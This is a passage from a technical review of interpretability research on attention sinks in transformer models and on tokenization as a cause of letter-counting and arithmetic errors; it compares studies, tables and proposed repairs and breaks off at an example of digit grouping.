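Ran-Milo and colleagues call each component necessary, which overstates the role of most of them. Without the query bias, the first position still received 0.251 of the attention, ten times what it would receive if attention were split equally among 40 tokens. The bias contributes to the sink but is not necessary for it, and the team acknowledges that other parts of the model must also contribute.

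The study's main lesson comes from comparing GPT-2 with other models, where none of the three components is needed for sinks to form. Llama models have strong sinks but no query bias. Gu and colleagues found sinks in 20% of heads in a model without position encodings, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found them in 74% of heads in a model without feed-forward layers. Both of these models followed the Llama design, so each lacked two of GPT-2's three components.

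A model trained without position encodings still forms an attention sink by other means. Ablation alone could not have revealed this, because removing the first position's encoding from the trained GPT-2 nearly eliminates the sink, which suggests that sinks depend on position encodings.

The circuit explains the sink in GPT-2, but the claim that all transformers form sinks through it is refuted. A remedy aimed at one component may therefore work only in models that use that component, and a new model designed without it may form a sink through other components.

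### A shared function without a shared circuit

Even if different models build sinks from different parts, the sinks may serve the same function. The circuit raises the first token's score, and the function is what that high score does for the rest of the model. Evidence about the circuit is not necessarily evidence about the function, and Ran-Milo and colleagues say their experiments leave the function open.

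Barbero and colleagues found a clear example of an attention sink acting as an off switch in Gemma 7B. One head in the first layer attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. In the example they plotted, the marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest. The head therefore adds a lot to the current token's vector after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

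They also propose that sinks have a broader function, which is to slow the mixing of information between tokens by keeping many heads inactive. Every attention layer mixes this information, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to tell apart. To test the idea, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker. This fits the proposal, but the model relies on that marker, so removing it could disturb the model in other ways too.

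If the proposal is right, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report support for both predictions in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained themselves. Other results fit less well. Among the model families that Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia showed clearer sinks at larger sizes. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues raised the longest training context from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the share of heads with sinks stayed at 46%. When they trained only on predictions with at least 2,048 tokens of context, the share fell to between 1% and 6%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. It is well established that some heads use a sink as an off switch, but researchers still disagree about why so many heads need one.

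### A task that cannot be done without a sink

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that the model must use an attention sink as an off switch for one kind of task. The input is a starting token with no content, followed by tokens with random content, one of which carries a trigger mark. At the trigger, the model must output the average content of all the tokens after the start, up to and including the trigger. At every other position it must output zero. The apostrophe head is similarly active after one kind of token and inactive otherwise.

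The argument is easiest to follow for a single attention layer and the first three positions:

1. Position 1 can attend only to itself and must output zero, so the starting token's value must be zero.
2. At position 2, if there is no trigger, the output is the weight on token 2 multiplied by token 2's value. This must also be zero, so either the weight or the value is zero.
3. If the value is zero, the layer has erased token 2's content. When the trigger comes at position 3, the layer can't include that content in the average.
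4. The weight must therefore be zero. Since the weights sum to one, all the attention goes to the starting token.

The full theorem allows for small errors and longer inputs. As the error approaches zero, the weight on the starting token approaches one at every position without a trigger. Ran-Milo also constructed a ReLU attention layer that solves the task exactly with no attention to the starting token. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. Trained models matched the theory, placing nearly all attention on the starting token under softmax and almost none under ReLU.

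The theorem holds however a model is trained, so it rules out the idea that sinks are always an accident of training. But for a model with several layers, it guarantees only that a sink forms at one position in at least one layer. This does not explain why 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B have strong sinks. The theorem also applies to language models only if they perform tasks of this kind, and the evidence that they do consists of examples such as the apostrophe head.

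### Designs with few sinks

If attention sinks form because they let a head output almost nothing, a model with a more direct way to do this should not develop them. A gate provides one by multiplying the head's output by a number that can be close to zero. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the head then doesn't have to direct its attention to a sink token to produce this result.

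Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with several kinds of gate. When each head's gate depended on the current token's vector, the share of heads with sinks fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. When the gate was a learned constant, the share was still 41.3%. A constant gate can scale down a head's output equally for every token, but it can't switch the head off for only some tokens. This difference is strong evidence that sinks act as off switches, because both models had gates but only the token-dependent gates could replace that function.

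Giving a model a dedicated sink works less reliably. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learnable sink like the one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. The learnable sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left it out of their final design.

Other remedies are harder to interpret because their effects fit more than one explanation. Li, Jiang and colleagues normalised each head's output separately in a 152-million-parameter model, which suppressed the sinks and improved the model's predictions. They attribute the result to more equal variance between positions. But normalisation also prevents a head from using a sink to output almost nothing. If the head attends to a token with a tiny value vector, normalisation scales the tiny output back up to standard size. The unnormalised sigmoid is similarly ambiguous, since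 it lets a head output nothing and also changes how variance falls with position.

Ran-Milo's proof paper cites the state-space model Mamba, which has no softmax attention, as an architecture without sinks. In November 2026, however, *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* reported a sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B. The first token's share grew with depth and, in the final layers, exceeded that of nearly all other tokens. Because Mamba has no ordinary attention weights, the paper measured an attention-like quantity for each channel of the model, so the two results may not concern the same thing. If the finding holds up, the sum-to-one rule is not the only cause of concentration on the first token.

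Sinks outside causal language models also suggest that different circuits can produce sinks with the same function. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers*. In BERT, sinks form on the markers that separate sentences, and in transformers that process images, they form on patches of plain background. BERT has no causal mask, so its sinks can't depend on a token that can attend only to itself. But separators and background patches carry little information, like the marker that opens a text, so they suit the same function.

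A more direct test of that function would be to take a gated model with few sinks, fix its gates open, and continue training. If the gates had been performing that function in place of sinks, more sinks should form.

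## Failures blamed on attention sinks

Attention weights sum to one, so attention given to a sink is unavailable to the rest of the input. Researchers have therefore blamed sinks for several failures, and Su and colleagues state in their survey that sinks make hallucination worse. But if a sink acts as an off switch, a head may attend to it because the rest of the input contains nothing useful for that head, in which case the model loses nothing. Removing sinks should reduce the failures if sinks waste attention, but should leave the failures unchanged or damage the model if sinks are off switches.

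### Repeating one word

Some language models, when asked to repeat a single word, eventually switch to unrelated text. Nasr and colleagues first described this failure in 2023, and it occurred in ChatGPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to attention sinks. In one of the paper's examples, Pythia-12B received the word "as" fifty times and continued with a passage about 3D printing.

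Their explanation, worked out mainly in Llama-2-7B, has four steps:

1. In the first layer, heads prefer to attend to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output looks different from that of later tokens.
2. One or two neurons (single units of a feed-forward step) in an early layer respond to this difference and write massive activations into the first token's vector, which turn it into a sink.
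3. In a long run of one word, each token receives an average of nearly identical values, which is almost the same as the value of one token alone. The first layer therefore can't tell the repeats from a first token.
4. The same neurons fire on the repeats. Later layers give the repeats far too much attention, and the output goes astray.

Yona and colleagues proved a version of the third step. Suppose $k$ tokens of other text come before $n$ copies of a word. After the first attention operation, the last copy's vector differs from that of the word on its own by at most

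$$\frac{2\,r\,k\,e^{\delta}}{n},$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector and $\delta$ is a constant that depends on the model's weights. Ten times as many copies reduce the limit to a tenth. In practice, a sink formed on the repeats after 450 copies in Llama-1-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B.

The team set the neurons' output to zero to test whether the same neurons act on the first token and on the repeats. The large values shrank in both places in all four models, which is good evidence for a shared mechanism. But the team measured the size of the tokens' vectors rather than what the models wrote, so the experiment does not show that the extra sinks cause the unrelated text.

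The proposed repair comes closer to showing that. While the model reads the prompt, the repair takes the sink neuron's value at the second token, where it is normally low, and copies it to every later token. The first token keeps its own value and remains a sink. Yona and colleagues give examples in which the repaired model goes on repeating the word, but no success rate. They did measure side effects on five standard benchmarks, in percentage points:

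| Benchmark | Llama-1-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

They call these changes negligible. Most of them are small, though Mistral-7B lost a little on all five.

The proof also suggests a rival explanation, because it extends to the whole network and does not depend on sinks. With enough repeats, the last token's final vector approaches the one the model would produce for that word with nothing before it. The model would then have in effect lost the instruction to repeat, and it would write whatever usually follows the word. The repair counts against this explanation because it changes only the sink neuron, but the evidence from the repair is only a handful of examples. A simple test is whether Llama-2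 also drifts when repeating "dust", "bit" or "Another", which does not create sinks in that model. If it does, extra sinks can't be the whole cause.

Other teams have checked only what happens inside the model. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports that a text made of one repeated token produced massive activations at every position in Llama-3.2-3B. Sixty-four copies were enough, which fits the formula, because no other text came first and $k$ was zero. Repeated tokens had this effect consistently in three of the five models, and more weakly in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) describes a similar build-up of attention on repeated input but does not call it the same mechanism.

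The claim that repetition triggers the sink mechanism has therefore been refined. No one appears to have independently tested the claim that this makes the model write unrelated text.

Repeated words can also cause errors unrelated to sinks. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14, and two larger Qwen models were right. Qwen2.5-1.5B spread its attention over the list in almost the same way as Qwen2.5-3B, which answered correctly.

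Venkatesh could read the correct count from the failing models' internal vectors at almost every layer. A feed-forward step 85% to 93% of the way through the network then wrote the wrong number, and setting that step to zero changed the answer. Ten repeats are far fewer than the hundreds that Yona and colleagues needed, so this result isn't evidence against their explanation.

### Hallucination in models that read images

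A vision-language model cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a token, which a language model reads along with the text. Such models sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture. The usual explanation is that sinks, which form on punctuation and on patches of plain background, take attention away from the patches that matter.

Some of the evidence is only a correlation. *SAGE* (2026) reports that 88.4% of hallucination errors came within five tokens after a sink token, which was often a punctuation mark. That figure means little without the comparable figure for correct words. If a caption had a punctuation mark every eight tokens, five of the seven tokens between marks would fall inside the window, whether right or wrong. *KVSmooth* (2026) also cites a strong correlation between sinks and hallucination, and adds that earlier work does not explain why sinks would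 trigger it.

Other evidence comes from repairs. In *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026), removing the two to ten most-attended tokens improved results, but removing more than ten made them worse. In heads dominated by sinks, the ten most-attended tokens were all background, and the informative token received about a tenth as much attention. But this method removes the most-attended tokens whether or not they are sinks, so it can't separate the effect of sinks from that of other tokens.

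*Vision-Language Introspection* (2026) added explicit sink removal to another method for reducing hallucination and found a negligible difference on two benchmarks. That method already relied on heads that sinks rarely dominate, so there may have been little left to remove.

Two more careful experiments changed the visual sinks themselves. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten models and found that an image token becomes a sink when its key resembles the text sink's key. They shifted the keys of these tokens so that they resembled the text sink's key no more than a typical image token's key does. The attention went back to the text sink, and the answers stayed the same.

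The softmax helps to explain why the rest of the image gains so little attention when the visual sink is deleted. Suppose the text sink has a weight of 0.60, the visual sink 0.30 and everything else 0.10. Deleting the visual sink rescales the other weights in proportion, to 0.86 and 0.14, so most of the freed attention goes to the text sink. Zhang, Martin and colleagues do find that visual sinks mislead people who read attention maps as a record of which parts of the image the model used, but that affects researchers' interpretations rather than the model's answers.

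Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, studied 25 vision-language models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Only ten formed massive activations on image tokens. In nine of those ten, an attention sink appeared for about 97% of the inputs with such an activation and fewer than 1% of the others. The team found the direction in the token's vector that triggers the activation and removed it from the input to the responsible feed-forward step, leaving the weights unchanged.

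The next test used yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture, a standard way to measure hallucination. Across eight of the ten models, 1,599 of 1,600 answers stayed the same after the change meant to remove massive activations. Many of the pictures had no massive activation to remove, so 1,600 overstates the size of the test. Based on the rates given for each model, about 610 of the questions involved a massive activation before the change and about 100 did afterwards, so removing them from about 500 questions altered at most one answer.

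The other two models, Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B, behaved differently when they wrote captions. Only 53% of Molmo2-8B's captions and 13% of Pixtral-12B's stayed the same, whereas removing a random direction left 88% and 63% unchanged. Pixtral-12B's captions also came closer to human ones, and its accuracy on general questions about pictures rose by 2.6 points. The visual sinks may do some harm in that model, although neither measure counts hallucinations.

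These results refute the claim that visual sinks are a general cause of hallucination, at least for questions about whether an object is present. Neither experiment removed punctuation sinks, so those may still contribute to errors in long descriptions.

### Poor use of long inputs

The strongest numerical evidence that attention sinks hurt performance on long inputs comes from an attempt to reduce them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes how Qiu and colleagues added a gate to the attention output of a 15-billion-parameter model, which cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. After both versions were extended beyond their training length, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of long-input tests, while the ungated model scored 31.7.

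That is a large gain, but the gate does more than remove the sink. It also lets each head adjust its output for every token, and it cut the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. Any of these changes could have helped with long inputs.

*Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) is a weaker case. Attention residuals let a layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers instead of adding them up. This design lowered the long-input scores of two small models trained on up to 12,000 tokens. A variant that also weakened the sinks recovered most of the loss, but this only returned the models to about the level of the original design that adds outputs up, and ordinary Llama models have strong sinks too.

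Among the models compared in *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), those that put more attention on the first 100 tokens did better on long inputs, and this share of attention accounted for 38% of the variation in performance. The correlation doesn't prove that sinks help, but it is some evidence against the view that they are a major cause of failure.

The September 2026 paper on million-token context reported a more direct test, although its models had only about a million parameters and read at most 768 tokens. The models had to find the value that belonged to a given key. One set learned to predict every token in the sequence as well as the answer, and another set, with the same architecture and data, learned to predict only the answer.

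| Training | Attention on first token | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Predict every token | 31.6% | 32.0% |
| Predict only the answer | 4.9% | 33.3% |

Nearly all of the sink disappeared, yet the models found the value about as often as before. This is not strong evidence, because neither set of models was good at the task. A model could score 25% just by returning any value in the text, so neither set had learned much that a sink could have impaired. Changing the training objective also affects more than the sink.

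The same paper's test of gating was inconclusive. The gate lowered the first token's share of attention from 31.6% to 26.1%, but that share varied from 8.9% to 45.5% across three training runs of the ungated model. The gates rarely switched a head off because they stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686 compared with 0.116 in the large model.

The paper also concludes that position bias does not follow the size of the sink, but its figures conflict. In one comparison at 768 tokens, the gated model's accuracy rose from about 22% when the answer was in the first tenth of the input to 50% when it was in the last tenth. In another comparison, which divided the input into quarters, its accuracy was 35.7% for the first quarter and 35.9% for the last. The first comparison would mean a strong bias toward the end of the input, which the second does not show.

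Researchers disagree about whether attention sinks harm a model's use of long inputs. The gate that Qiu and colleagues added is a promising repair, but nobody has isolated how much of the improvement comes from the gate's effect on the sink. Deleting the sink from a trained model can't settle the question either, because Xiao and colleagues found that the model depends on it.

### Removing sinks from diffusion models

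Removing attention sinks harms diffusion models much less than it harms autoregressive language models. An image diffusion model starts from random noise and refines the whole picture over many steps. It has no causal mask, and its sinks move from step to step instead of staying on the first token.

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, identified the most-attended position in each head at each step of Stable Diffusion 3 and reduced its weight to practically zero. They generated images for 553 prompts with and without the change, starting from the same noise. Their main score measures how well the image matches the prompt, and they treated changes below 0.002 as negligible:

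| Sinks removed | Change in match with prompt |
|---|---|
| Top position per head, one layer | −0.0005 |
| Top position per head, three layers | +0.0009 |
| Top five positions per head, one layer | +0.0011 |

Removing the sinks neither noticeably improved the match nor made it worse. The match should have improved noticeably if the sinks had been drawing attention away from the prompt, and should have got worse if the model had needed them to follow the prompt.

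The sinks still affected the images. In a separate test on 64 prompts, removing the top position changed how the images looked about six times as much as removing a random one. Removing more positions also lowered a score that predicts which images people prefer. With 50 removed, the score fell by 0.020 more than after random removal. Even then, the match with the prompt stayed stable, so a benchmark that measured only the match would have missed the effect.

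Masked diffusion language models, which fill in missing words over several rounds, seem similarly robust to losing sinks. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Rulli and colleagues in which masking the strongest sinks during generation caused only minor drops in performance, again with no reported gain.

These results do not apply directly to ordinary language models. In the Stable Diffusion 3 layer with the most concentrated attention, the strongest sink received only about 10% of the attention, compared with almost half in Qiu and colleagues' model. Diffusion models also revise every position repeatedly, so they may have other ways to pass on the same information.

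### Letting the first token read the prompt

In *BOS Summary* (November 2026), Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues kept the sink but changed what it contains. The first token normally attends only to itself, so it holds no information about the prompt. They lifted the causal mask for that token alone, at a single layer, so that it could attend to the whole prompt while the model read it. They left the rest of the model unchanged and did no retraining.

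They tested four vision-language models on several benchmarks, including M3CoT, which requires several steps of reasoning about a picture, and POPE, the source of the hallucination questions that Ngnawé and colleagues used. All the scores in this table come from prompts that asked the model to reason step by step:

| Model | M3CoT, unaltered | M3CoT, altered | POPE, unaltered | POPE, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
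| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.99% | 65.14% | 84.91% | 85.01% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.92% | 68.08% | 88.08% | 89.29% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.44% | 51.73% | 82.18% | 82.76% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.62% | 61.06% | 85.14% | 84.73% |

The change improved reasoning in all four models, by 1.4 to 2.3 points. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but all are in the same direction. Two text-only models also improved, and Gemma-3-12B rose from 70.05% to 77.29% on maths questions. The effect on hallucination was mixed. Gemma-3-12B got slightly worse, and Gemma-3-4B scored 83.94% when it answered without reasoning first, which is higher than either of its scores in the table.

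The altered first token also attracted less attention, but this is weak evidence that sinks waste attention, because the model with the larger reduction had the smaller improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's share fell by 2 points, and the average score rose 3.60 points above the best alternative method. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the share fell by 52 points and the score rose by 1.36. The two models were evaluated on different tests, so the comparison is rough.

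The repair's success does not by itself confirm that the ordinary sink was harming reasoning, because the repair also adds a summary of the prompt, which the original model lacked, at a position every later token already attends to. Zhu and colleagues found that the altered token's vector could be used to identify its prompt among 500 candidates up to 97% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B. That information could improve reasoning even if the ordinary sink had done no harm.

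## Letter counting, arithmetic and strange words blamed on tokenization

Tokenization happens before the network runs, unlike attention sinks and position encodings, which operate inside it. Researchers have blamed it when models miscount letters, get long sums wrong, or produce nonsense in response to certain strings. In the best-known example, chatbots in 2024 often answered two when asked how many r's are in "strawberry".

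### How a word becomes tokens

Most language models use byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large collection of text (Sato and Sasano, 2026, *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*). Each merge becomes a rule, and the tokenizer applies the rules to new text in order of priority.

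Suppose the first four rules are e+r, b+er, r+y and ber+ry. The letters of "berry" then go through these stages:

1. b, e, r, r, y
2. b, er, r, y
3. ber, r, y
4. ber, ry
5. berry

The model receives only a number that identifies the token and looks up the embedding for that number. Nothing in this step specifies which letters the token contains.

Different models split the same word differently, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates with "strawberry". In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI's GPT-4o splits it into "st", "raw" and "berry". To count the r's from these tokens, the model must have learned that "st" contains none, "raw" one and "berry" two, and then add them up.

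Tokenization could explain why a model lacks information about spelling, but a mistake in counting the letters needs another explanation. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) quotes a model that correctly spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and still counted two r's. This single anecdote shows that a wrong count can follow a correct spelling.

### Three studies from 2024

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, rejected the tokenization explanation. They asked nine models how often a letter occurred in each of 500 English words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and eight smaller open models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. When Xu and Ma forced the tokenizer to split each word into single letters, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. They also tried putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, but none of these separators helped every model.

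However, their test contained few words like "strawberry", in which the letter to be counted appears more than once. The letter always occurred at least once, and 1.22 times on average, so the right answer was "one" for at least 78% of the words. A program that always answered "one" would have beaten all eight open models and nearly matched GPT-4o. Llama 3's score also ranged from 22.4% to 55.4% over six phrasings of the same question, so the effects of phrasing could easily have hidden a modest effect of tokenization.

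Zhang, Cao and You (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. They used random strings made from two letters, such as "abbab", and varied the format to control how the tokenizer split them. In a plain string, each token usually covers two to four letters. Putting spaces or commas between the letters keeps them in separate tokens, but each letter often shares its token with a separator. Using both quotation marks and commas gives every letter its own token.

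The model either answered directly or followed instructions to keep a running count. These are the percentages of correct answers when GPT-4o mini counted the a's in 1,000 strings per condition:

| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
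| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

In the shorter strings, giving each letter its own token raised accuracy by 51 points with a running count and by 21 points without one. In the longer strings, no format helped much unless the model kept a running count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested only with a running count, also improved. Its accuracy at counting a's in the longer strings rose from 50.6% with plain strings to 91.4% with commas.

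Fu and colleagues blamed counting itself. They asked eight models how many times each letter occurred in each of 10,000 English words, with no reasoning before the answer. GPT-4o, the best of them, miscounted at least one letter in 17% of the words. The models rarely listed letters absent from a word but made far more errors on letters that occurred more than once.

Errors correlated more strongly with the number of repeated letters in a word (0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model) than with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). When a letter occurred exactly twice, the error rate was similar whether both copies were in the same token or in different tokens.

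This is weaker evidence against tokenization than it seems. Splitting a word into more tokens leaves fewer letters in each, which should make counting easier, but words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which should make counting harder, so the two effects could partly cancel. A model could also list r among the letters of "berry" without having learned that the token contains two r's, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

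### Why the studies disagree

The studies differed in their material, in what they changed and in whether the models reasoned first:

| Study | Models | Material | What changed | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Ma | GPT-4o and eight open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters | English words | Single-letter tokens or separators | Not requested in the token test |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Random two-letter strings | Separators | With and without for GPT-4o mini, always for Claude |
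| Fu and colleagues | Eight, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o | English words | Nothing; they compared words | None |

Reasoning explains much of the disagreement. Separating the letters helped most when the model kept a running count, which Xu and Ma did not ask for in their token test. In a separate experiment with the usual tokens, they did ask for reasoning, and GPT-4o's accuracy approached 100%.

Reasoning can work around tokenization as well as help with the counting, so this result does not rule out tokenization as the obstacle, although they took it as further evidence against that explanation. In one of their examples, Llama 3 began its reasoning by writing "c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e", which put the letters into its output, where later steps could attend to them separately.

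The choice of test strings probably explains some of the remaining difference. Tokens made of random a's and b's rarely appear in ordinary text, so models have had little chance to learn how they are spelled. Separating the letters should therefore help more with these strings than with familiar words.

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tried to resolve the conflict. They objected that inserted separators lengthen the input and make it unlike the model's training text, so they left the words intact and looked for properties that correlated with errors. The seven models they tested had to answer with just a number. When the task was to count a letter, correct answers had an average correlation of only −0.05 with the number of tokens, compared with −0.31 with the number of times the letter occurred.

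Tokenization mattered more when the model had to give a letter's position than when it had to count letters. GPT-4o scored 89% on counting but only 63% to 65% on finding the first or last occurrence of a letter. It was right less often when the letter was in a longer token, with correlations of about −0.25. These correlations are weak, but for GPT-4o they were the strongest of any property Uzan and Pinter measured on the position tasks.

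### Splitting a word is not the same as training on letters

Another problem with Xu and Ma's forced splitting is that a model trained on whole tokens may not use single letters the way a model trained on letters would. Similarly, removing a part from a trained model is different from training a model without that part.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models ordinary multiple-choice questions split into single characters, then compared the internal vectors at each layer with the embeddings of the original tokens. The models were apparently putting the words back together. At the best layer, the vectors of Gemma-2-9B matched about 96% of the original tokens, and those of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B matched between 51% and 71%.

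To test whether this affected the answers, Yang and colleagues removed the component of the letters' vectors that pointed towards the word they spelled. Accuracy dropped substantially when they removed it from the early layers onward, but hardly changed when they started in the late layers. Blocking attention between a word's letters in the early layers also reduced both word recovery and accuracy.

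If the same thing happens when a model counts letters, a model given b, e, r, r, y soon has something close to its usual vector for "berry", so forced splitting doesn't remove the influence of tokenization. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues did not test letter counting. Their result does undermine another of Xu and Ma's arguments. Models could still judge whether a film review was positive when its words were spelled out, which Xu and Ma took as evidence of reasoning about characters, but the models may simply have recovered the words.

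Models differ widely in how well they handle text split into unusual tokens. *Broken Tokens?*, a 2025 paper, reports that splitting a set of school science questions into characters lowered scores by 3.6 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, 21.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 49.0 for OLMo-2-7B. A null result from forced splitting in one model is therefore weak evidence about other models.

*StochasTok* (2025) instead changes the training by showing a model many alternative splits of the same word, either during its original training or afterwards, which teaches it more about spelling. This supports the idea that a single fixed split limits what a model learns about letters, but also shows that the limit is not permanent.

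### How models learn to spell

Sato and Sasano trained a small classifier to tell from a token's embedding alone whether the token contained a given letter. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 84.0% with embeddings from GPT-J, a 2021 model, and 66.7% with embeddings from a small model they had trained themselves. For the small model, accuracy was 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% on tokens of seven or more.

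Some of this information comes from tokenization itself. Sato and Sasano replaced every letter of the training text at random, which removed all meaning and normal spelling. A model trained on the result with byte-pair encoding still scored 58.2%, while one trained with whole words as tokens scored 50.0%. The merge rules leave traces because the letters at the edge of one token affect which token can come next. With a specially designed tokenizer, the score fell from 62.4% to 50.1% when the researchers scrambled the tokens to destroy these traces.

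These results refute the claim that a model trained on tokens cannot have any information about the letters in them. But they cover only whether a letter is present, not how often it occurs.

The best evidence that tokenization makes spelling harder to learn comes from Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*. They argue that ordinary text rarely mentions the letters in a word because readers can see them. To measure the effect, they trained small models on tasks such as deleting a letter from a sentence or reversing its words letter by letter. Some of the models had an extra module that let each token attend to its letters. The table shows how many training steps the models needed to acquire the character tasks, with tokens of four random letters:

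| Vocabulary | Parameters in main model | Standard model | With letter module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 10 million | More than 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 tokens | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 tokens | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 tokens | 10 million | More than 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 tokens | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 tokens | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

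The module has only about a million parameters, so the extra size can't explain the gain. A standard model needed 150 million parameters to learn about as fast as a 10-million-parameter model with the module. In the standard models, the skill appeared suddenly, after a number of steps roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{V \times K},$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $K$ the number of letters per token. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the training needed by about 1.41. In the table, the factor is 1.44 for the 45-million-parameter model and 1.36 for the largest.

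This confirms that tokenization delays learning about letters in small models. It doesn't show that tokenization causes miscounting, because Cosma and colleagues deliberately left counting out of their tasks.

Training on bytes removes the problem because each English letter is then a separate unit. Cosma and colleagues note that such models learn more slowly and need more data, which is why most developers still use tokens. *Bolmo* (2025) is an attempt to bring bytes to newer language models. A byte-level model would still have to count, so its errors on repeated letters would help show how much of the failure remains once the letters are visible.

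### How newer models score

By late 2025 the leading chatbots answered the original "strawberry" question correctly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives examples from November 2025 in which small variations on it still caused errors in ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini failed when the question misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and included a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained models on the original question. These few examples were hand-picked, so they don't give an error rate, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. They are still a good reason not to use the original question as a test.

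Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters in *SyntaxBench*. No task involved counting how often a letter occurs. The closest was giving the length of a string, on which Qwen3.5 scored 69.8% with 2 billion parameters, 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. Several models almost always recognised whether a string contained a given letter. But when asked to copy the text between two numbered character positions in a document of a few hundred words, the best model succeeded only 6.75% of the time.

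Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same length. Their models' tokenizers cut the random strings into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 letters compared with 3.2 for the English words. Random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a significant difference, which fits the tokenization explanation, but another 172 comparisons showed no significant difference.

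Their other main piece of evidence is that when the models answered without thinking, they gave the correct length for 97.7% of English words that were a single token but only 46.2% of those with six or more. This result is harder to interpret. If the only problem were that tokens hide letters, single-token words should be the hardest. Words with more tokens are also longer, and length alone could explain the decline.

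Thinking also helps only partly. It reduced the decline, from 100% to 75%, but it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score on a palindrome-detection test from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt included four examples.

The claim that tokenization causes miscounting is incomplete. Tokens make information about letters, especially their positions, harder for models to learn and use, but models also fail at the counting itself.

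### Digits grouped from the wrong end

A similar claim about arithmetic had a cleaner test. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, studied addition in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizers group digits in threes from the left. The sum 8765432 + 4567890 = 13333322 then looks like this:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 876 543 2 | 456 789 0 | 133 333 22 |
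| From the right | 8 765 432 | 4 567 890 | 13 333 322 |

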